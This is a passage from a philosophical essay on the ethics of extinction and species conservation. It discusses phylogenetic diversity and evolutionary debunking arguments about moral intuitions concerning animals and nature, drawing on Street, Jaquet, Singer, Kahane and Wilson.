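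None of this supports Pyron's picture of ordinary turnover, because even Wiens and Saban accept that people have raised the extinction rate. The rate also matters less to the ethics than the biologists' debate suggests, just as whether a murder is wrong doesn't depend on the city's death rate. Wiens and Saban concede that losing many island species might have trivial consequences for people, but they still hold that every living thing has inherent value and that causing extinctions is morally wrong. They didn't get that conclusion from their count of genera, but they show that a person can reject claims of a mass extinction and still want no extinctions at all.

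### Does any species deserve to exist?

According to the argument from accident, the beggar's-tick is here because of luck, so it has no right to its place. This argument depends largely on what "deserve" means. Feinberg, the philosopher who tied rights to interests, pointed out that anyone who deserves something deserves it *for* something, such as effort or wrongdoing. A runner deserves a medal because she ran fastest. No species, including the beggar's-tick, has done anything of that kind, so no species deserves to exist.

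But no species deserves to die out either. "It doesn't deserve to exist" can mean that a species has done nothing to earn its existence or that it ought to die out, and the argument wrongly moves from the first meaning to the second. A newborn baby has done nothing to earn its life, but it would be monstrous to treat that as a reason to kill it.

The argument also covers human beings. If Gould was right, our own species is as much an accident as any other. Each of us is an accident too, since a different sperm cell would have produced a different person. One could reasonably answer that people matter because they can think and feel, but then their value depends on what they are like, and their accidental origin makes no difference to it. The same must be true of other species, some of which can also feel.

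Rolston calls the underlying mistake the genetic fallacy, which here means judging a thing's present value by its origin. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because a mould had contaminated one of his dishes, yet the drug cures infections as well as one that chemists planned.

It would also be a mistake to think that surviving species deserved to survive. Rolston is tempted by this view. He grants that on a strict evolutionary theory rare species are "random accidents", but he adds that a surviving species must fit its surroundings reasonably well, and calls a rare flower "a botanical achievement". The flower is an achievement only in a loose sense, because nobody tried to produce it. Some species also survived by luck, as mammals did when an asteroid impact wiped out the large dinosaurs.

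Luck matters just as much for the species that died out. The dodo was well adapted to an island without people, rats or pigs, and had no time to adapt when sailors brought all three. Pyron describes extinction as pruning the poorly adapted, and says it is "doing its job" when newcomers outcompete native species. But extinction has no purpose, and the role of chance is a good reason not to think of extinct species as failures.

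Even if Conway Morris is right that evolution repeatedly produces similar adaptations, that wouldn't help show which species should exist either. Parasites have evolved independently many times, which makes them nearly inevitable, but that is no reason to think they should exist.

Whether a species should have come into existence is a different question from whether it should continue to exist. Evolution could have produced countless other species, and nobody thinks we have wronged them by failing to breed them. Similarly, nobody has a duty to have a child, but parents have strong duties to a child they already have. Defenders of the beggar's-tick therefore only have to show that destroying it now would be wrong, not that a world without it would always have been incomplete.

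### What can't be replaced

Coyne compared causing extinctions to destroying half the books in a library and promising that authors will write new ones. New species wouldn't replace the lost ones, because evolution depends on chance events that are unlikely to recur. Lenski's bacteria couldn't reliably repeat one evolutionary change even in a laboratory flask, so there is little reason to expect the Ecuadorian toad to evolve again.

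The strength of this argument depends on what one wants to keep. If a species is a lineage, as Rolston thinks, it can't come back whatever evolution does, so contingency adds nothing to the argument. But if the design is what matters, as Cline thinks, then it is important whether that design evolved more than once. The wolf's way of hunting existed in two unrelated animals on two continents, so when one was lost, something similar remained, which wouldn't happen with a design that evolved only once.

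Being irreplaceable doesn't make a thing good. A well-shuffled pack of cards is almost certainly in an order that no pack has been in before, but nobody minds shuffling it again. So conservationists need some other reason to think a species is worth having. If they have one, the accidental course of evolution makes protecting the species more urgent, because it won't evolve again once it is extinct.

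However, the accidental course of evolution does not help us choose between species, because no species could evolve twice. This applies to the barred owl as much as to the spotted owl.

### Waiting for recovery

Pyron thinks life will recover slowly, as it always has, and that this is "guaranteed by history". He writes that within a few million years of the asteroid, modern mammals, birds and amphibians had replaced the species it wiped out.

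Recovery is less certain than he suggests. Past recoveries began after the disaster had ended, but Coyne points out that people, unlike ice sheets, won't go away unless they destroy themselves. Hatfield and colleagues say that nobody knows how recovery would work while humans take so much of the available space and food. They also doubt that new species could soon restore the variety of old lineages. Island Conservation's *In Defense of Biodiversity* asks whether a new subspecies of daisy on a railway track would make up for the loss of rhinos.

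The recoveries that palaeontologists have studied took millions of years, and perhaps eight or nine million after the worst extinction, 252 million years ago. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. So even if life does recover completely, the recovery will come too late to matter to anyone who cares about human beings, including Pyron. He seems to recognise this, because his essay ends by asking how we will live in the meantime.

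New species will also come too late for the toad. They do nothing for a lineage that has ended or for animals that starved when people cleared their forest. The argument can appeal only to someone who values the amount of variety in the world and doesn't care which species provide it.

Even that person should hesitate. If people wiped out 30% of species and numbers then recovered steadily over five million years, the world would have on average 15% fewer species during that time than before. That is an enormous loss by any measure that adds up variety over time, and it seems small only if one compares just the beginning and the end.

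She could answer that the survivors may eventually diversify beyond the old level, as mammals did after the dinosaurs, raising the total over a billion years. This is possible, but nobody can predict it, and it would also be a reason to welcome Grey's asteroid. I suspect most people who reach that point will conclude that they never cared only about the total.

Pyron makes a related mistake by counting species only within one region. About 140 introduced reptile species now breed in South Florida, he says, so even if all of the roughly 50 native ones died out, the region would be 90 species better off. But the introduced species already existed elsewhere, so the world would gain no species from their arrival, and it would lose every native reptile that lives only in Florida.

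### Can evolutionary history rank species?

Even if every species is irreplaceable, some may be more so than others. The tuatara, a lizard-like reptile of New Zealand, is the last species of an order that split from its nearest living relatives more than 250 million years ago. Wiens and Saban compare it with a species of garter snake, one of 36 in a genus about ten million years old, and suggest that losing the tuatara could be the greater loss.

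Biologists can measure the evolutionary history of a set of species. They draw a family tree in which the length of each branch represents a period of time, and add up the lengths of the branches that connect the species. The total is the set's phylogenetic diversity.

Suppose species A and B split from each other 2 million years ago, and their shared line split from species C's 50 million years ago. Their evolutionary tree then has a branch of 2 million years each for A and B, a shared branch of 48 million years leading to both, and a branch of 50 million years for C, which add up to 102 million years.

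| Species lost | History lost (million years) |
|---|---|
| A | 2 |
| C | 50 |
| A and B | 52 |
| A and C | 52 |

If A goes extinct, only 2 million years of evolutionary history are lost, because B still carries the 48 million years they share. If both go extinct, 52 million years are lost (2 + 2 + 48). A planner who could save two of the three species should therefore save C and either A or B. If she could save only one, the choice wouldn't matter, because each species alone preserves 50 million years.

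A species' rank therefore depends on what happens to its relatives. If B has an even chance of dying out, the expected loss from A's extinction is 2 + ½ × 48 = 26 million years, thirteen times the figure in the table. The tuatara ranks so high partly because all its close relatives died out long ago. If a few had survived, it would be the same animal with a lower score. The measure is still reasonable, since the last copy of a book is also more precious than one of many, but the score doesn't describe the animal's own worth.

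The numbers also aren't ages. All three descend from the same ancestors of 50 million years ago, so C isn't older than A and hasn't evolved for longer. The difference is that C has spent that time without a close living relative.

The Zoological Society of London's EDGE of Existence programme focuses on species that are both evolutionarily distinct and globally endangered. The programme's *The importance of evolutionary history in conservation* (2021) explains that new features have more opportunity to evolve along longer branches of the evolutionary tree, so branch length can stand in for the variety of features. It reports that the extinction of 84 mammal species since 1500 erased 250 million years of phylogenetic diversity, about 3 million years per species. Cardillo, in *Phylogenetic diversity in conservation*, notes that the idea has produced a huge academic literature but has had limited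 influence on practice.

The philosophers Clare Palmer and Bob Fischer asked in 2021 whether conservationists should prioritize evolutionary history. They considered arguments from biodiversity, option value, ecosystem resilience, historical value and beauty, and found that each gives only fairly weak support for doing so.

Palmer and Fischer question whether resilience is a good reason to conserve distinctive species as insurance, in case the world needs their unusual features after some great change. They think it highly unlikely that the world will need them in the next hundred years or so. The chance grows over longer periods, but so does the chance that the species will have died out by then despite our efforts. Over thousands of years, one would also need an argument for why the Earth's ecology should take one form instead of another, when there may be no people left to benefit from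 it.

The argument from option value seems better, but it depends on branch length being a good guide to features. Branch length is an imperfect guide because two recently separated species can differ a great deal and a long branch can contain little change.

Someone who values the process that produces species, as Rolston does, might instead prefer a group that is splitting rapidly into new species to a solitary survivor. On that view A and B, which separated only recently, could be a better choice than C. Palmer and Fischer cite research suggesting that a species' past distinctiveness isn't strongly correlated with its future evolutionary potential.

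They still think the five arguments together justify programmes like EDGE, because conservationists have paid too little attention to evolutionary history in the past. They don't think the arguments justify putting evolutionary history ahead of every other kind of biodiversity. That seems about right, although a sentientist will give this history little weight in itself, since a tuatara's pain is no worse because its lineage is ancient.

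The beggar's-tick would rank low on any such list because it has so many close relatives. If there is money to save only one of two plants, that may be a reason to save the other. But a low rank gives a developer no reason to dredge the mudflat, because destroying the beggar's-tick wouldn't save the other plant.

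## Does the evolved origin of our moral feelings discredit them?

Evolution produced both the species and the people who judge which of them matter. Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* that any social animal as intelligent as we are would acquire a conscience, though not necessarily the same one as ours. If people had grown up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he said, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

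Darwin argued that if humans were raised under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would want a milder way to control its population. Darwin doubted it, since some human societies killed baby girls for that purpose. Another critic, Frances Power Cobbe, feared that virtue would not survive if people accepted Darwin's account of how it evolved. Darwin hoped that few people's belief in virtue was so fragile.

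If bees had a conscience, a bee who spared her brother would presumably feel guilty, much as we would if we killed ours. If our own conscience is the one that suited our ancestors, it is hard to see why a strong feeling about a mouse or a marsh should count as evidence of whether it matters morally. This is a problem for anyone who relies on considered intuitions about burning cats or the last elm, and equally for people who feel sure that only human beings matter.

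### How a debunking argument works

Philosophers call this sort of challenge a debunking argument. Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, gives the example of Pam, who comes home after a night out and sees a kangaroo sitting at her kitchen table. Then she remembers that she has eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms, of a kind that makes people see marsupials. The argument against her belief goes like this:

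- Cause: Pam believes there is a kangaroo because of the mushrooms.
- Unreliability: the mushrooms make people see kangaroos whether or not there are any.
- Conclusion: Pam's belief is unjustified.

It doesn't follow that there is no kangaroo. A reliable burglar alarm that stayed silent would give Pam a reason to think the kitchen was empty. The mushrooms only take away her reason for thinking there is a kangaroo in it. She could still justify her belief in another way, such as by asking a sober neighbour to look.

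There are two ways to show that a source of beliefs is unreliable. One is to show that it has no connection with the truth. During the 2010 football World Cup, for example, people treated the choices of Paul the octopus as predictions, and some of the resulting beliefs were true, but only by luck. The other is to show that the source has a record of producing false beliefs, as horoscopes do.

A debunking argument doesn't commit the genetic fallacy that Rolston complained of. How Fleming found penicillin doesn't affect whether it works, because we can test it. But when a person's only ground for a belief is that it seems true to her, the reason it seems true matters a great deal.

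### Street's dilemma

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) makes a debunking argument against realists, who think that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. Rolston is a realist in this sense. Svoboda argued that nobody could observe mind-independent value, and Street adds an account of why people would believe in it even if it didn't exist.

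Her first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Across cultures, people tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. They could have believed the reverse, but creatures that attacked their children and rewarded their enemies would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

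Street thinks our ancestors inherited unreflective tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and that these influenced the moral judgements people later learned to express and question. She doesn't claim that the judgements themselves are inherited. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own. If we had evolved more like lions, our considered views about infanticide would probably be different.

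Realists have to say how evolution's influence on our values relates to moral truth. If there is no relation, relying on those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat would arrive only by extraordinary luck, and most of our moral beliefs would likewise probably be false. Realists may answer that people can correct their inherited values by reflection. Street replies that reflection consists of testing some of our values against others, so if evolution distorted all the values we started with, comparing them won't reveal which are true.

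Evolution might instead have led us toward moral truths, because ancestors who grasped them did better than those who didn't. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one explains more. Parents who felt that they ought to feed their children were more likely to feed them, so more of their children survived. This explanation works whether or not the feeling was correct. By contrast, nobody can explain why believing in cliffs and predators helped our ancestors without supposing that cliffs and predators existed. Street's argument therefore doesn't undermine ordinary factual beliefs.

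### Can realists escape?

One reply, which David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg have defended in different versions, is that evolution led us to moral truth indirectly. On this view, evolution favoured creatures that valued survival, and because survival really is good, it gave us a true belief. Jaquet notes the common objection that this assumes survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in dispute. A bee could argue in the same way that the good of the hive is what matters, that evolution led bees to serve the hive, and that it therefore led them to the truth. If the same moral truths hold for bees and people, at least one of us is wrong, and we can't use this reasoning to find out which.

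Michael Huemer thinks that people grasp moral truths with the same intelligence they use for everything else. Similarly, seeing stars did not help our distant ancestors, but eyes suited to seeing things on Earth can also see stars. Street answers that grasping moral truths would require a highly specialised ability, which is no more likely to be an accidental by-product than the human eye is. Huemer would deny that the ability is specialised. Advanced mathematics gives him some support, since nobody's ancestors needed it to survive. But mathematicians usually end up agreeing about whether a proof works, while careful people still disagree about whether the last man alive would do wrong by destroying other living things.

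Other realists either defend the idea Street finds unscientific, that moral attitudes track moral facts, or try to do without it. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this idea fail. *Reason monolithism* (2023) examines T. M. Scanlon's realism, which does not need the idea, and concludes that it escapes Street's dilemma as she stated it but faces another version.

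*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, a 2011 Harvard seminar handout, presents the common response that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and it seems absurd that what we ought to believe depends on our attitudes. Street accepts that her argument extends to reasons for belief. Someone who finds this result absurd can reasonably suspect a mistake in the argument without knowing where it is. Debunkers also rely on a rule about belief, since they expect everyone to stop trusting beliefs from unreliable sources.

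### Favouring one's own kind

Street's argument can't settle a dispute between someone who thinks animals matter and someone who thinks they don't, because it applies to both beliefs. Other philosophers have tried to debunk only one side. Jaquet targets the belief that human interests matter more than the similar interests of other animals. He thinks the main support for this belief is that it seems obvious, and that it seems obvious largely because of tribalism, our tendency to favour members of our own group.

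Very little can set off this tendency. In 1973, Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel told people they were being divided into two groups at random, then asked them to share out money anonymously. The participants favoured their own group, and cared more about giving it a lead over the other group than about getting it as much money as possible.

People also seem to treat "human" and "animal" as groups of this kind. Children in many cultures believe that humans are not animals, and it takes a good deal of schooling to change their minds. Tendayi Viki and colleagues asked British volunteers to match English and French names with words that suggested people, such as "citizen", or animals, such as "wild". The volunteers paired animal words with French names more often than with English ones. In other studies, people who agreed more with speciesist statements also agreed more with racist, sexist and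 homophobic ones.

Jaquet gives two reasons to distrust beliefs that come from tribalism. The first is that tribalism evolved. People have lived in tribes for at least 50,000 years, and tribalism helped them trust fellow members they had never met, whatever the moral truth was. The second is that tribalism has a bad record, which includes racism. In one experiment, employers invited applicants with typically white names to 50% more interviews than equally qualified applicants with typically black names. The second reason is better because it doesn't require any view about evolution and moral truth.

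The evidence that tribalism causes speciesism is less convincing than the evidence that tribalism produces false beliefs. Viki's volunteers may see foreigners as a little like animals without seeing animals as a kind of foreigner. The link between speciesism and other prejudices could have another source, such as a preference for hierarchy. Tribalism may also produce some true beliefs, such as that we owe more to family and friends than to strangers. Jaquet answers that those beliefs probably come from other evolved tendencies and may be unjustified too. But many readers will be more confident that they have special duties to their children than they are of any part of his argument.

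### Loving animals and eating them

An earlier paper, Jaquet's *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, traces the same belief to what psychologists call the meat paradox. Most people who eat meat think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, but at some level they also believe that producing meat harms animals and that they don't need to eat so much of it. This conflict causes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. People can end it by giving up meat or by changing their minds about animals. In one study, for example, volunteers credited animals with fewer mental capacities after eating beef than after eating nuts.

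Jaquet and Florian Cova tested whether this discomfort also leads people to rank animals' interests lower, in three online studies with about 1,500 meat-eaters. Participants first answered questions about how often they ate meat. In the third study, some then read an ethical argument for vegetarianism, and others read about its health benefits. Everyone rated their agreement with statements such as that we should always put human interests above those of animals. In all three studies, people who had just read about harm to animals, or about ethical reasons not to eat meat, agreed more strongly that human interests come first.

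Perhaps some of them were annoyed, since the ethical argument ended with a call for everybody to go vegetarian. That explanation fits the second study less well, because the researchers compared a description of how livestock live and suffer with one of how farmers grow grain.

A more serious objection is that people who read nothing about animals also tended to put human interests first. Jaquet replies that meat-eaters always feel some dissonance, so the experiments only increased it. The 81 vegetarians who took part mostly rejected the speciesist statements, but they may have become vegetarians because they already rejected such views. Jaquet therefore points to an experiment in which describing an animal as more or less intelligent changed people's views of the moral standing of tapirs, but not of pigs.

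This is good evidence that convenience affects how people judge the animals they eat, but much weaker evidence that it explains why they rank human beings above animals in general. Among the meat-eaters in Jaquet and Cova's studies, the correlation between eating meat often and agreeing with speciesist statements was only 0.17, so how often people ate meat accounted for about 3% of the variation in their answers.

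Hopster (2019) reaches a similar verdict in *The Speciesism Debate*. He thinks speciesist intuitions are a promising target for debunking, because they benefit the people who have them whether or not they are true. But he says Jaquet hasn't shown that eating meat is the main reason people hold them. He also objects that Jaquet defines the speciesist belief differently from Singer, so the findings don't bear directly on Singer's dispute with speciesists.

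Jaquet suggests that his two arguments are stronger together, and describes how to combine them. Suppose that a woman is 80% confident that human interests matter more, and that tribalism and dissonance each contribute 20 percentage points. Her justified confidence is then at most

80 − (20 + 20) = 40%,

so she should no longer believe it. This calculation assumes that the two influences don't overlap. If people come to see pigs as outsiders because they eat them, subtracting both figures counts some of the same influence twice. Nobody has measured either figure, and mine are invented.

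If the belief loses its support, the opposite belief isn't automatically justified. Jaquet argues that other intuitions then decide the matter, such as the intuition that merely biological differences are irrelevant. But that intuition doesn't count against the view of someone who ranks pains by the sufferer's ability to reason.

### Does impartial concern escape?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use evolution to defend one moral principle while debunking its rivals. They accept that evolution explains why people put themselves and their families first. The principle they defend is Sidgwick's, that one individual's good is no more important "from the point of view of the universe" than another's. Natural selection is unlikely to have favoured this belief, because ancestors who gave strangers' children as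 much as their own would have left fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people accept the principle through reason. Since it concerns individuals, not only human beings, it seems to cover mice too.

Darwin also thought that concern for animals had no direct evolutionary purpose. He called it one of the latest moral acquisitions and wrote that it "seems to arise incidentally" as our sympathies widen. This partly supports de Lazari-Radek and Singer, but it also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve insight into moral truth. Feelings that evolved for the benefit of a small group may have spread to more and more creatures through habit and example. So the fact that a belief gave our ancestors no advantage doesn't show that it came from reason.

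Andes's *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* (2019) argues that impartial benevolence is also open to debunking, and Cofnas (2020) devotes a chapter of his Oxford thesis to how a debunking explanation of it might go. Crisp (2025), in an article with the same title as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, agrees with them that evolution makes egoism more vulnerable than utilitarianism, but is more sceptical overall.

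Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants de Lazari-Radek and Singer their claims about evolution but argues that their argument still undermines itself. Under their principle, everyone's good counts equally, but the principle doesn't specify what anyone's good is. To apply it to a mouse in a trap, we must also believe that suffering is bad. Evolution explains that belief better than almost any other, since an animal that enjoyed injury would leave few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit favouring one's family, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. Anyone who keeps that belief despite its evolutionary origin may therefore have to accept that favouring one's family could be justified too.

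De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that if every theory of what is good for people has an evolutionary explanation, we are back where we started and can choose between the theories on other grounds. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members discover that they admire their leader only because somebody brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great at all, rather than resume their old disagreement about what made him great.

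Kahane's worry applies to any selective debunking argument, including Jaquet's. Jaquet replies that the evidence that tribalism evolved is much better than the evidence that our whole capacity for moral judgement did. This is a reasonable defence against the general charge, but it doesn't protect the belief that suffering is bad, which has an evolutionary explanation at least as good as the one for tribalism. His argument from tribalism's bad record avoids the problem, because disliking pain has no similar history of leading people into error.

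### The badness of pain

Street denies that pain helps realists, though it may seem to be a special case because a person in pain doesn't need a theory to tell her that it is bad. After taking certain drugs or having certain operations, some patients say they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If that sensation is still pain, it is hard to believe that it is still bad for them. If it is no longer pain, then minding a sensation is part of what makes it pain, so the badness of pain depends on an attitude.

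A realist can accept most of this. Pain may be bad only because the sufferer minds it, and still be bad whatever anyone believes about it. As Street allows, many animals can mind a sensation without being able to reflect on it, so on both views the mouse's pain is bad for the mouse whether or not any human agrees.

But Street discusses only whether pain is bad for the creature that has it, not whether a mouse's pain gives a person a reason to open the trap. Minding our own pain has an obvious evolutionary explanation and minding a mouse's doesn't, so a debunker needs a different explanation for each.

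### Biophilia

Concern for nature may have an evolved source of its own. In *Biophilia* (1984), the American biologist E. O. Wilson proposed that people have an "innate tendency to focus on life and lifelike processes". People who paid attention to plants and animals and felt drawn to places rich in them would have eaten better and lived longer. Wilson thought some of this attraction became part of human nature, and hoped to build a conservation ethic on it.

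The same year, Roger Ulrich provided a well-known piece of evidence by comparing the records of 46 patients who had recovered from gall bladder surgery in a Pennsylvania hospital. Half had a window that looked out on trees, and the other half, matched for age, sex and other factors, had one that looked out on a brick wall. The patients who could see trees went home about three-quarters of a day sooner and took fewer strong painkillers.

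Susan Mineka and Michael Cook showed laboratory-raised monkeys videos edited so that another monkey seemed terrified of either a toy snake or flowers. The viewers learned to fear the snake but not the flowers, which suggests that evolution can prepare an animal to respond to particular living things.

The philosophers Yannick Joye and Andreas De Block criticised the biophilia hypothesis in 2011, partly because its supporters define it so loosely. If loving dogs and dreading snakes both count as evidence for it, it is hard to say what would count against it. Ulrich's study doesn't show that a liking for trees is innate either, since his patients had grown up in a culture that finds trees restful, and those without a view of trees faced a brick wall, which is dull to look at. People have also destroyed many species, so any inborn affection for other living things must be weak or easy to override.

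Even if Wilson is right, this gives conservation only limited support. People would need contact with living things, which is a good human-centred reason to protect some of them. But Ulrich's patients didn't need a rare tree, and a view of the beggar's-tick wouldn't have helped anyone recover faster. An evolved liking for nature also wouldn't show that nature has value in itself, just as our evolved liking for sugar doesn't show that sugar does.

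An evolved liking for green places might even undermine the case for conservation. A debunker could say that people are appalled by the last man only because their ancestors did well in such places. If so, their reaction is no evidence that forests have mind-independent value.

However, biophilia explains some kinds of concern much better than others. It could explain why people love lakes and meadows, but hardly why anyone cares about a weed on a mudflat. No hunter gained by wanting every species to survive, and those who killed mammoths presumably gained by killing them. So the debunker has a better case against favouring attractive species than against the principle that it is wrong to wipe out any species without a weighty reason. Miralles and colleagues' finding that sympathy falls with evolutionary distance also supports this. As with impartial benevolence, though, evolution's failure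 to explain the principle doesn't make it true.

The same test applies to people who feel that nature is there for us to use. Ancestors who felt free to kill and clear land would often have gained by it, so evolution can explain indifference to nature about as well as love of it. Kahane's warning applies to a critic who debunks the conservationist's feelings but trusts his own. The critic might answer that he has no belief to debunk, because he merely sees no reason to care. That is fair if he only doubts that the beggar's-tick has value, but if he claims that only human beings matter, he holds a moral belief whose origin can be questioned in the same way.

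### If value depends on valuers

Street concludes that realism is mistaken, not that nothing matters. In her view, value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things. On one version of this view, a person's reasons are those she would accept once she had made her judgements fit together. If so, it is no coincidence that evolution led us to value much of what is valuable, because value arises from our evolved attitudes.

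Callicott describes a botanist who values the beggar's-tick for its own sake. She can learn exactly how evolution and her upbringing produced her love of plants and go on loving them without making a mistake. Evolution also explains why she loves her children, and she doesn't love them any less for knowing it.

On this view, people can still be wrong. Street's example is someone who thinks that a person's belonging to an outside group is a reason to treat that person worse. He is mistaken if this judgement wouldn't survive comparison with his other judgements. Jaquet's findings are therefore still useful, but as a test of consistency. If a woman disapproves of prejudice and wishful thinking, and learns that her low opinion of pigs comes from one or the other, she has reason by her own standards to reconsider it.

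It is harder to give reasons to a person who doesn't share these standards. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard also thinks that all value is value for some creature, but argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that this is enough to give animals a claim on everyone. Every animal treats its own good as worth pursuing for its own sake, and she thinks we have to respect this in other animals because we do the same ourselves. Street's example of people who had evolved like social insects raises a doubt about this. They might value their own survival only so far as it helped the community. Such people would value many things without treating themselves as ends, so Korsgaard's argument couldn't start from the value they place on themselves.

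Anyone who, like Street, makes value depend on valuers therefore has to accept that Darwin's bees might be right, by their own standards, to kill their brothers, and that a perfectly consistent person who cared nothing for animals would be making no mistake. Other people could still have good reasons to stop that person from hurting animals. Such consistent indifference is probably rare. If Jaquet is right, most meat-eaters already think it wrong to harm animals without need, so a defender of mice can appeal to something they believe. Few people have a settled attitude to a weed on a mudflat, so its defender has to start from something more general, such as people's dislike of needless destruction.
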